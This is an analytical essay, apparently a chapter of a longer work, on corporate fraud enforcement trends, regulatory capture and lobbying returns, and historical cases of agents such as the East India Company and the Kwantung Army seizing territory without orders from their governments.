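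JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has repeatedly paid for misconduct. In 2005 it paid $2.2 billion to settle claims that it had helped Enron deceive investors. In 2013 it agreed to pay $13 billion over misleading sales of mortgage securities, many of them by banks it had since bought, and paid another $920 million for understating trading losses in London. It pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to manipulate currency prices, and in 2020 it paid $920 million because its traders had placed fake orders for metals and government bonds.

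JPMorgan's 2013 mortgage settlement equaled nearly three quarters of its profit that year. Yet the board raised chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for the year to $20 million, and the bank earned more than $58 billion in 2024. The bank belongs in the category "penalized but left in place".

Andersen's fate helps to explain why prosecutors treat banks this way. Its conviction put tens of thousands of people out of work, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, and the Supreme Court reversed it three years later, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since relied heavily on deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charges if it complies. JPMorgan's 2020 settlement took this form. These agreements spare innocent employees, but they also give large companies reason to expect that they probably won't be destroyed by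 a conviction.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American enforcement against companies has since become much lighter. The SEC brought 348 actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 784 in 2023, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* reports that this is the lowest total in more than three decades.

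Listed companies and their subsidiaries benefited most from the drop in SEC enforcement. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports 16 new actions against them, down from 56 the year before. Settlements totalled $184 million, and only 63% of the defendants who settled paid anything, compared with an average of 92% in 2017–2025. The median payment was $1 million, according to NYU Law, which helps maintain the database behind these counts.

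The previous year's money totals obscure the decline. The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion for fiscal 2025, but Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of that to one judgment in an old case over the financier Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. The decline is clearer in the timing of that year's cases. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* finds that the agency filed 93% of its actions against listed companies before its leadership changed.

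The SEC defends the lower numbers as a choice of quality over quantity. In *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), it criticizes its previous leadership for bringing 95 cases over poor record-keeping and promises to concentrate on fraud, which can take two years or more to investigate. The objection to counting cases is fair, because fining a firm for unsaved messages does little to deter accounting fraud.

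So far, though, cases about false or missing information have fallen too, from about 22 in fiscal 2025 to 8 in 2026, although their share of the actions against listed companies rose from 39% to half. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts ten accounting and auditing cases in calendar 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. If the SEC is right about how long fraud cases take, the number of cases should recover by 2027 or 2028.

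Some changes help detect fraud and compensate its victims. Legal 500 reports that the SEC paid more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal 2026, up from $60 million to 48 people. The SEC also returned $731 million to investors, nearly three times as much as the year before. But it has abandoned its 1972 rule barring companies that settle from publicly denying the accusations. Most of the cost of fraud to a company comes from lost reputation, so letting it settle and then tell customers it did nothing wrong could weaken the penalty more than a smaller fine would.

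Criminal prosecutions have been falling for much longer, under presidents of both parties. Federal prosecutors filed 10,909 white-collar cases in fiscal 1995 and 4,332 in 2024, according to Justice Department records used in *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), by the research centre TRAC. *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026) reports that the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 1986. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) gives 2,008 cases for the six months to March 2026.

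Few of these cases concern companies that deceived investors. Of the 428 prosecutions in TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026*, 13 (about 3%) were for securities fraud, and many of the rest involved benefits, bank loans or health care. Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026) uses a narrower count and reports 51 financial fraud prosecutions in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 73.

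The Justice Department still charges companies. *Criminal Division's Fraud Section Announces Historic Year of Accomplishments* (2026) lists 15 corporate cases in 2025. Three were indictments, the Fraud Section's first against companies in more than 15 years.

The department's priorities have shifted, however. An October 2026 directive emphasizes health care fraud, government contract fraud, and tax and tariff evasion, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. Most of these are offences against the government rather than investors. *DOJ Shakeup Has Old, New Fraud Units Vying For 'Lanes'* (Bantz, 2026) reports that the department has also moved significant resources from its older white-collar section to a new anti-fraud division.

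Since March 2026 the whole Justice Department has also let companies avoid prosecution if they report themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*. There must be no aggravating circumstances, and the company must give up its illegal profit. Unlike a cartel member, a company that commits fraud alone has no partner that might confess first, so the offer will work best where employees have a good reason to report the fraud to the authorities.

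President Trump has also granted clemency to convicted executives. In March 2025 he pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had found guilty of lying to investors. The pardon ended prosecutors' effort to get about $680 million from Milton for shareholders. In November 2025 Trump freed David Gentile, an investment manager, less than two weeks into a seven-year sentence for a $1.6 billion fraud. Mother Jones' *The many ways Trump is kneecapping white-collar crime enforcement* (2026) also lists a pardon for the former head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who was convicted over the company's weak controls against money laundering.

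Abandoned cases affect far more companies than pardons do. *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*, by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate power, counts 205 corporations that have escaped enforcement actions begun under the previous administration. The count includes cases that don't involve fraud.

### Deceptive firms or failing ones

Many frauds come to light because the company is already in trouble. Dyck and colleagues describe how specialist lawyers file suits and search a company's reports whenever its share price falls sharply. They also cite research showing that companies start more frauds in booms, when investors check less. A company that lies to raise cheap capital may never face a lawsuit if it grows enough to repay everyone, but it gets caught if it runs out of cash.

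The Andersen experiment supports this suspicion. By the narrower measures, extra scrutiny roughly tripled the number of frauds detected, and most of the companies involved had stayed in business. Without Enron's collapse, most of those companies would probably have kept their frauds hidden and held their market position.

But exposure can also cost a solvent company a lot, especially if it deceived people it depends on. Among the companies in Karpoff, Lee and Martin's sample that survived the proceedings, the reputational loss was even larger, at $3.83 for each dollar of inflated value.

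A rough calculation suggests how strongly exposure might select against deceptive companies. Suppose a fraud lasts two years on average, so that half of all frauds end each year, and a third of those end in exposure. One in six deceptive companies is then exposed each year. If each permanently loses a quarter of its business, in line with the average reputational loss, deceptive companies as a group lose about 4.2% of their business a year. That exceeds the 2.8% needed to cancel out the extra growth of aggressive firms in the invented industry used earlier.

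But losses vary widely around this average. Enron and Wirecard lost everything because they depended on constant new credit, while JPMorgan survived because it had profitable businesses and customers who stayed. The result also depends on enforcement. If the detection rate fell from a third to a fifth, the yearly loss would drop to 2.5%, and the deceptive companies in the example would grow slightly faster than the honest ones.

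## When firms gain influence over their regulators

A firm can lower its chance of punishment by winning over the officials who enforce the rules or the politicians who write them. If it succeeds completely, the regulator stops restraining the firm and starts restraining its competitors. Economists agree that this happens but disagree about how often, because a decision that helps an industry may instead be an honest mistake or good policy.

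### Why small groups win

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can help an industry by subsidizing it, fixing its prices, hindering substitutes for its products or keeping out new competitors. He expected most industries to prefer barriers against newcomers over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the money.

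One of his examples was the American quotas on oil imports. They cost the country at least $5 billion a year, though the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Spread over about 200 million Americans, the cost came to $25 each, too little for most of them to find out about the quotas, let alone campaign against them.

The number of firms also affects their incentive to lobby. Suppose ten equal firms would share a benefit of $2.5 billion, and a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of getting it by five percentage points. The campaign would be worth $12.5 million to each firm, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. With a thousand firms, it would be worth only $125,000 to each, and all of them would rather let the others pay. ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's confidence in small groups of producers to the economist Mancur Olson, but Stigler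 himself called it only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can spend more on lobbying.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, weight limits were tighter where railway hauls were short and trucks competed most strongly. But when he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates could have been due to chance.

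Politics can also favour small firms over large ones. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%.

### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that people often allege capture without proving it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that a lawyer with railway clients expected capture.

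Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this method because every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. To prove capture, they say, a researcher must give an account of the public interest that critics could disprove, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The researcher must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

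Proof that firms deliberately influenced a regulator is the hardest to find. The recent fall in SEC enforcement helps listed companies and may well harm investors, but that doesn't show the companies caused it. Germany's regulator helped a fraudulent company when it defended Wirecard, but perhaps only because it believed the wrong side.

The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's test for capture exceptionally demanding and notes that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture. Stigler's method probably overcounts it, so the true frequency is likely somewhere in between.

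Capture also comes in degrees. Weakly captured regulation does less good than it could but still more good than harm, while strongly captured regulation leaves the public worse off than if the government abolished or entirely replaced it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most or all regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives examples of rules that may help both the public and large firms. Large companies can afford safety tests for new drugs more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

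Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. In recent decades, critics have more often complained that firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, two federal agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Stigler's followers often recommend deregulation to cure capture, but deregulation would give firms that want weaker rules what they want.

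### Lobbying after mergers

If concentration makes lobbying more worthwhile, companies should lobby more after they merge. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tests this on American companies, most of them listed, from 1999 to 2017. It compares the merging companies' combined lobbying spending before the merger with the total afterwards, so that combining two budgets does not look like an increase.

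After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15% to 35%. Merging companies also became 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and those that had a team mostly kept using it. The increases were larger when the companies were big or were in the same industry. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and some of those estimates could be due to chance.

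Companies that choose to merge may be more ambitious and might have lobbied more anyway. Cowgill and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, based on economy-wide merger waves that affect some companies more than others, and got similar results. They also found little extra lobbying in the six months before a merger, so companies were probably not lobbying just to get the deal approved. But the paper has not been peer reviewed, and a 2023 study it cites, by McCarty and Shahshahani, found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

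The merging companies had average revenue of about $3 billion per half-year, so the increase in lobbying spending was less than 0.01% of revenue. Even so small an increase could matter if a little lobbying buys a lot of influence.

### What a dollar of lobbying returns

The most striking estimate of the return on lobbying concerns a tax break that Congress passed in 2004, which let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of at most 5.25%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies that had lobbied for it gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.5 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

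This calculation attributes the entire tax saving to lobbying, as though Congress would never have passed the law without it. If lobbying raised the law's chances by only one percentage point, the expected gain would fall from $220 to $2.20 per dollar spent on lobbying. The estimate also leaves out companies that lobbied for bills that failed. Stephen Mazza, a co-author, told the newspaper that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

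*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) avoided both problems by studying all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007–2008 and estimating how far lobbying changed each policy's chance of becoming law. In *Lobbying for Power*, Kang reports that the average change was 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing interests cancelled each other out. The average return was still over 130%. For a policy worth $1 billion to a company, 0.05 percentage points is worth $500,000, so even a campaign with a very small effect can pay for itself.

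A study of a climate bill that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010 estimates that the average return on lobbying was above 400% and that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points (summary by EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*). Both estimates depend on economic models. Even if the average return was that high, the next dollar might earn less, which may be why companies don't spend far more.

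### Politicians on the payroll

Italian records show more about how influence affects a market, because local politicians in Italy can keep ordinary jobs while in office. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records of all Italian firms, workers and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. They count a firm as connected in any year it employed a local politician. On average, 4.5% of the firms in an industry were connected, but connected firms employed a third of all workers, according to the economists' own summary in *Microeconomic Insights*.

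Relative to their size, market leaders employed more politicians than their direct competitors and produced fewer patents. Firms that employed politicians were more likely to survive, and their sales and workforce grew faster, but their productivity did not. We would expect this pattern if leading firms used political connections instead of innovation to stay ahead, though large, old firms may patent less per employee for other reasons.

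To test whether political connections cause firms to grow, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms connected to parties that narrowly won local elections with firms connected to parties that narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The firms connected to the winners grew considerably more afterwards, again with no gain in productivity.

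Connections can also help an economy by getting firms past pointless red tape. Microeconomic Insights reports that bureaucracy costs Italy about 4% of its output, and that connections recover 1.2% but cost 3% in the long run by discouraging innovation and new firms. These are rough figures from a model, and the comparison of close elections is much firmer evidence.

Most of these politicians were town councillors, who could hardly capture a state, but a local permit can be worth a lot. An earlier version of the study, by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), quotes a builder who said that a future mayor had offered him farmland at the price of building land and promised a permit to build on it. The permit came a few days after the election.

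### American airlines before 1978

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Stigler noted that by 1971 it had not let in a single new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier). Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled domestic service and approved none. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to passing their test, but even here they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy.

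The board did not control airlines that flew only within a single state, so its critics could compare their fares with regulated ones. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while the slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. Senator Edward Kennedy publicized such differences in hearings in 1975. President Carter later made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the board, and Kahn began to loosen its rules. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

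Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation, but United, the largest, supported it because the Civil Aeronautics Board had held back its growth. The airlines also had less profit to defend than their fares suggest, because they couldn't compete on price and had spent much of their potential profit on frequent, half-empty flights. The economist Sam Peltzman later argued that regulation becomes easier to abolish once the protected firms have used up its benefits in this way.

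Several of the protected airlines did not survive competition. Braniff went bankrupt in 1982, and Pan Am and Eastern shut down in 1991. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares in 1993 were about 22% lower than they would have been under regulation. But mergers later left four airlines with about 80% of domestic traffic, so abolishing the regulator did not permanently prevent concentration.

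### State capture in South Africa

State capture means private interests influence appointments and decisions across a whole government. In South Africa, the Gupta family, which owned mining, computer and media businesses, gained such influence under Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018. A commission led by Judge Raymond Zondo investigated from 2018 to 2022 and found that state capture had tainted about R57 billion of public spending. Nearly all of it came from the state's rail and electricity companies, and at least R15 billion went to the Guptas' network. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

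The commission also described how public bodies lost the ability to stop this. Mcebisi Jonas, then deputy finance minister, testified that in 2015 one of the Gupta brothers had offered him the post of finance minister and R600 million, and that he had refused. The tax agency lost many experienced investigators under a head whom Zuma appointed in 2014.

People outside the network's control brought it down. The country's ombudsman, Thuli Madonsela, published a damning report in 2016 that called for the inquiry, and a court later ordered Zuma to set it up. The large banks closed the Guptas' accounts, and in 2017 journalists obtained a huge collection of the family's business emails. Zuma lost control of the governing party that December and resigned as president two months later, under pressure from the party's new leaders.

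South Africa has undone only part of the damage. President Cyril Ramaphosa said in February 2024 that the state had recovered about R8.6 billion, or 15% of the tainted spending. The United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers in 2023, and the first major trial collapsed that year after a badly run investigation. Zuma went to prison in 2021 for refusing to testify and served about two months.

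The Guptas rate as "cut back" in 2018 on the outcome scale, because they lost their South African businesses but kept their freedom and presumably much of the money. American airline regulation lasted more than four times as long as Zuma's presidency, yet Congress could end it by changing one law. South Africa, by contrast, had to rebuild its investigating agencies before it could punish anybody.

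### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

A dispute over American merger enforcement shows how hard it is to tell capture from ordinary compromise while it is happening. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks to large organizations. The department said the merged company and Cisco would together control more than 70% of the American market for these networks.

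The department settled in late June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell a line of networking products for small businesses and to license some of Juniper's software to competitors. Critics objected that the complaint had been about large customers, who don't buy the small-business products.

In July the department fired two senior officials in its Antitrust Division, Roger Alford and William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford said in a speech the next month that lobbyists with political connections had bypassed the division and that senior department officials had given them what they wanted. The department denied this, said it had settled the case on its merits, and accused Alford of self-promotion. Officials also told Axios that intelligence agencies favoured the merger because it would strengthen an American competitor to China's Huawei. HPE has defended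 the settlement as good for competition.

One American safeguard for such cases is the Tunney Act of 1974, which requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement serves the public interest and makes the company disclose most of its contacts with officials about it. Congress passed the law after claims that the Nixon administration had settled with the conglomerate ITT in return for money for the Republican convention. Judges have almost always approved the settlements they reviewed. In November 2025, Judge Casey Pitts granted a request from a group of state attorneys general to take part in the review of the HPE settlement.

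Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the department's complaint can serve as the account of the public interest, and the company's use of well-connected lobbyists is evidence of deliberate action. It is less clear that the lobbying caused the settlement, because many cases settle just before trial and the government could have lost this one.

Similar questions have come up since. Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, left in February 2026, a month before the department settled with Live Nation mid-trial. In July 2025 the broadcaster Paramount paid $16 million to settle a personal lawsuit by President Trump over a television interview, and about three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission approved Paramount's sale to Skydance. Critics called the payment a bribe, while Paramount said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the approval. If the critics are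 right, it was partly extortion, because the government used its power over mergers to get something from a company. That weakens merger control as much as capture does, but it is the government that has power over the company.

### Money and power

In a 2017 article, *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the economist Luigi Zingales describes a feedback loop in which firms use profits from market power to gain political power, which they then use to protect their market power. He calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Florence.

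Such a loop can fade out or run away. Suppose that every dollar of profit buys enough influence to bring in k more dollars of profit, part of which buys more influence, and so on. One dollar of initial profit then grows to

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k),

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.2, the total is only $1.25. If k is 0.8, the total is $5, and lowering k to 0.6 would halve it. If k is 1 or more, the loop continues until something outside it intervenes.

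For a typical large American company, k seems to be small. The lobbying that follows a merger costs at most $360,000 a year, so even a 400% return would earn the average merging company less than $2 million, compared with yearly revenue of about $6 billion. But lobbying records leave out some kinds of influence, such as the promise of a future job. For a business like the Guptas', which depended heavily on state contracts, k was probably much higher.

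Reforms meant to curb firms' influence over government can give them new ways to gain it. In the early 1990s, Italian prosecutors exposed a vast bribery network in the Clean Hands investigation. Reformers responded by moving power closer to citizens, which created nearly 130,000 local elected positions. The share of large firms employing a mayor or other senior local politician then rose sharply, according to Microeconomic Insights.

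Zingales puts much of his hope in independent journalists and prosecutors. Both helped in South Africa and Italy, but they work best against secret or illegal influence, and some of the most durable protection for firms is open and legal. The United States has propped up sugar prices for most of the past ninety years, largely by limiting imports. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that this costs consumers more than it earns producers, with a net loss of about $1 billion a year, or $3 per American. Sweet makers have lobbied against the limits for decades, but Congress keeps renewing them.

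## Territory taken by companies and officers without orders

A captured regulator is an agent that has stopped serving its principal, the government that gave it its powers. Armies and trading companies have gone further and conquered whole countries without orders from their capitals. The political scientist Nicholas Anderson studies such cases in *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024). He uses that term for territory that a state's agents take without authorization from its leaders, who then keep it.

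His opening example is Sind, a territory the size of New York State that is now a province of Pakistan. In early 1843 Sir Charles Napier, a general of the British East India Company, marched in with about 3,000 men, beat an army nearly four times as large and exiled the local rulers. Nobody in London had approved this. The Company's directors condemned Napier and called for the territory's return, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair disgraceful. But the cabinet kept Sind, and Napier became its governor. William Gladstone, a member of that cabinet, later explained that keeping Sind seemed less harmful than abandoning it.

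### One in five conquests

Anderson collected 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power gained territory by coercion. He found enough evidence to classify 251 of them, and in 55 of those (22%) no leader in the capital had authorized the seizure. Britain accounts for 20 of the 55, France for 19, Russia for seven, Germany and Japan for four each, and the United States for one. The earliest was in 1818 and the latest in 1932.

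Anderson counts only foreign territory that was inhabited or claimed by someone else and was taken with the intention of keeping it. This excludes temporary military occupations and purchases such as Alaska. He calls a case intentional if the head of government or a senior minister ordered or approved it in advance. To call a case inadvertent, he looked for a primary source or at least two secondary sources indicating that no such official had done so, and he found them for all but three of the 55 cases.

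Under this rule, only leaders in the capital count. Napier's superior in India, the governor-general Lord Ellenborough, had already said he would confiscate the lands of any local ruler who proved hostile, and he later defended the conquest to Queen Victoria. According to *British Annexation of Sind in 1843* (2008), some historians blame Napier's desire for glory and wealth, while others see the annexation as part of a search for a way to defend British India. If the second group is right, the seizure was unauthorized only in that nobody had asked London.

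Some cases are probably misclassified. Anderson suspects that the true number of unauthorized seizures is higher than the count, because leaders who have lost control of an army have good reason to hide it. But the count could also be too high, since leaders who secretly wanted a territory would have reason to blame a disobedient officer for taking it.

The data also leave out every seizure that failed or that the capital refused to keep. Anderson excluded these because failed planned conquests are hard to tell from ordinary wars or brief occupations, and unauthorized seizures that the capital rejected often left almost no trace. If an officer claimed an island and a minister quietly told him to leave, few historians would have mentioned it.

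The 22% therefore doesn't measure how often governments kept territory that their agents seized without authorization. They kept 55 such seizures, which would be 92% of the total if they refused five others and 25% if they refused 165. Anderson thinks it plausible that unauthorized seizures failed more often than planned ones, because agents prepared them less well and leaders found them easier to disown. If so, they made up more than 22% of all attempts.

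About one in five attempts at conquest by all states since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without orders from their civilian superiors, according to data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee that Anderson cites. In April 1983, for example, General Muhammadu Buhari's troops took several islands in Lake Chad from Chad against the orders of Nigeria's elected president. By the end of that year the army had overthrown the president and made Buhari head of state.

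### Why governments keep what they did not order

Anderson explains unauthorized seizures as a principal-agent problem, which arises when an agent knows more than its principal and wants something different. An officer on a frontier worries about the enemy nearby and may hope for promotion, while ministers in the capital also have to consider costs and relations with other powers. In 1852, when a British commodore started a war in Burma on his own initiative, London had to wait about four months for a reply to a message.

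A government may have reason to keep a territory that it would not have ordered its agent to take. Suppose a province is worth £2 million to a government and would cost £3 million to conquer and £1 million to govern. No sensible minister would order the conquest, because it would lose £2 million. But if a general has already spent the £3 million, keeping the province gains the government £1 million. If ministers withdraw, opponents at home may also accuse them of deserting their countrymen, and ministers may fear that a retreat would encourage revolts elsewhere.

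Agents can exploit these pressures. When Cecil Rhodes set out in 1890 to acquire what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the government in London would feel obliged to rescue them if anything went wrong.

Governments were almost certain to find out when companies or officers took territory without orders, but the penalties were small, and governments often promoted the people who had disobeyed them. Deterrence therefore failed for a different reason than it does with cartels.

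Anderson argues that leaders refused territory mainly when they feared what other states would do if they kept it. They could face economic isolation, war with a strong local state or a clash with another great power. Governments that plan a conquest can prepare for these dangers or choose an easier target, but an unauthorized seizure gives them no time to do either.

### What the telegraph changed

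Anderson measured how well leaders could control their agents by checking whether each territory had a station on the world telegraph network when the great power acquired it. Ten of the 131 acquisitions with a station (8%) were unauthorized, compared with 45 of the 120 without one (38%).

He found a similar difference for geopolitical risk. He calls an acquisition risky if, for example, the territory belonged to another great power or its ally, bordered a great power, or belonged to a strong regional state such as the Ottoman Empire. Of the risky acquisitions, 9% were unauthorized, compared with 32% of the others.

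Both differences shrink but remain when Anderson controls for the year, the distance from the capital, whether there was a wider war, and several features of the expanding state. With these controls, an acquisition was 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorized if the territory had a telegraph station, and 14 points less likely if it was risky. The result for risk is weaker because it loses statistical significance when he controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorized cases occurred.

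The telegraph result doesn't show that monitoring reduced conquest. Suppose ten officers each want to annex the district next door. Without a telegraph, all ten act first and their government keeps everything they take. With one, all ten ask first, and the government might approve every request and end up with the same land, or it might stop nine of the officers. The unauthorized share falls from 100% to zero either way, and data that include only completed conquests can't distinguish the two cases. Planned conquests became more frequent in the late nineteenth century, while the telegraph was spreading, so better communications clearly did not stop governments from wanting territory.

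Companies and governments built telegraph stations where there was already trade or an official presence, and leaders probably paid more attention to those places anyway. Controlling for distance and date only partly separates the effect of the telegraph from the effect of that attention.

Even a perfectly reliable telegraph line carried only what people chose to send. Anderson quotes a historian of Russian Central Asia who found that the officers' real power came from their monopoly on information, because ministers had no other reports to check the officers' arguments for war against. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who commanded French troops in Algeria, recommended burning instructions so as not to be tempted to read them.

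The exceptions suggest that quick communication is not enough when ministers are preoccupied or cannot control their forces. According to Anderson's notes, six of the ten unauthorized acquisitions with a telegraph station were of German colonies during the First World War, when ministers had more urgent concerns. Another was Manchuria, where ministers learned of the plot in time but could not make the army obey.

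### Manchuria and Fiume

In 1931 the Kwantung Army, a Japanese garrison of about 10,400 men, guarded a small leased territory and a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Anderson describes how two of its officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, planned to seize the whole region, which had 30 million inhabitants. Japan's constitution put the armed forces under the emperor instead of the cabinet, and the cabinet depended largely on the army for news from Manchuria.

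On 15 September a Japanese consul telegraphed Tokyo that the Kwantung Army was assembling troops, and the War Ministry sent a general to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters telegraphed a warning to the plotters, who moved the attack forward by nine days, to 18 September. When the general arrived, they took him to dinner, where he drank until he passed out. That night a lieutenant blew up a piece of the Japanese railway so that the army could blame Chinese soldiers.

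By the next afternoon the army held the city of Mukden. The cabinet feared Soviet intervention and economic sanctions, so it ordered the army not to widen the conflict. These fears faded over the following months. The local Chinese commander had told his troops not to resist, the Soviet Union stayed out, and the other great powers did little. Newspapers and the public cheered the army, while officers in Japan plotted coups and assassinations.

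The cabinet fell in December, and its party lost 127 seats in the February 1932 election. In March the army set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, which Japan recognized in September. Ishiwara received a medal and an early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister.

By 1932 the Kwantung Army had thus prevailed over its own government. Other states tolerated the conquest. Japan walked out of the League of Nations in 1933 over the League's criticism and kept Manchuria until its defeat in 1945. A foreign tribunal finally punished Itagaki, who was hanged in 1948.

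In 1919, Italy's government refused territory that had been seized for it without orders. After the First World War, Italian nationalists wanted the Adriatic port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, which Italian, American, British and French troops were jointly occupying. That September, the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio set out for the city with 186 soldiers. Troops ordered to stop him joined him instead, and he took Fiume with more than 2,000 men, without anyone being killed.

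The prime minister, Francesco Nitti, ordered a blockade but soon softened it because he feared public anger. He could not keep the city, because Italy owed its wartime allies the equivalent of $3.5 billion and needed more American credit, and President Woodrow Wilson insisted that D'Annunzio leave. In November 1920, under Nitti's successor, Italy agreed with Yugoslavia to make Fiume an independent state. D'Annunzio refused to leave and declared war on Italy. The Italian army and navy attacked on Christmas Eve, a warship fired two shells at his palace, and he gave up the city within days.

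D'Annunzio's regime counts as removed in 1920, after fifteen months, but he escaped punishment. Italy's refusal to annex Fiume lasted only until 1924, when Benito Mussolini, who had taken power in 1922, annexed it with Yugoslavia's agreement.

Anderson attributes the different decisions to the different risks, which is plausible but hard to establish from two cases. Domestic politics also differed. Italian nationalists won only a handful of seats in the election two months after D'Annunzio's march, so Nitti had less to fear from voters than Japan's ministers did. Manchuria is also an awkward fit for the theory, because Anderson counts it as a risky acquisition in his statistics but explains its acceptance by saying the risks came to look manageable. If we infer how much risk leaders saw from what they decided, no case could contradict the theory.

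France provides a closer comparison because its officers seized the same territory twice. In 1873, a French officer took Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, without authorization, and the government gave it back, partly because it feared how Germany and Britain would react. Another officer took it in 1882–83. This time the government expected little trouble and kept it, but a war with China followed.

### The East India Company

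The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. It resisted control from home early on. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the laws on the subject, the House of Commons resolved in the 1690s that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless Parliament forbade it. The Company told its agents to ignore the resolution and show rival traders no mercy.

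In 1757 the East India Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. A trading firm now governed more than 20 million people. Parliament first responded by claiming a share of the revenue, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

The Company soon ran out of money. Its wars were expensive, its warehouses were full of unsold tea, and a famine killed millions in Bengal in 1769–70. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. That year's Regulating Act created a governor-general with a council and a Supreme Court in Bengal, and required the directors to show ministers their letters from India.

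This worked badly. Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784* reports that most of the council constantly opposed the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and that corruption remained as widespread as before. *Hastings's Administration*, a chapter in an old history of India, adds that Parliament never defined where the court's authority ended and the government's began, so the two came into conflict.

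Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further by separating the Company's trade from its government of India and setting up a Board of Control, chosen from the king's advisers, to supervise that government (History Home, *1784 India Act*). The directors kept the trade and most appointments, but ministers could now change the directors' political instructions. The Act also called conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of this nation" (quoted in *Pitt's India Act*). It barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from home unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to.

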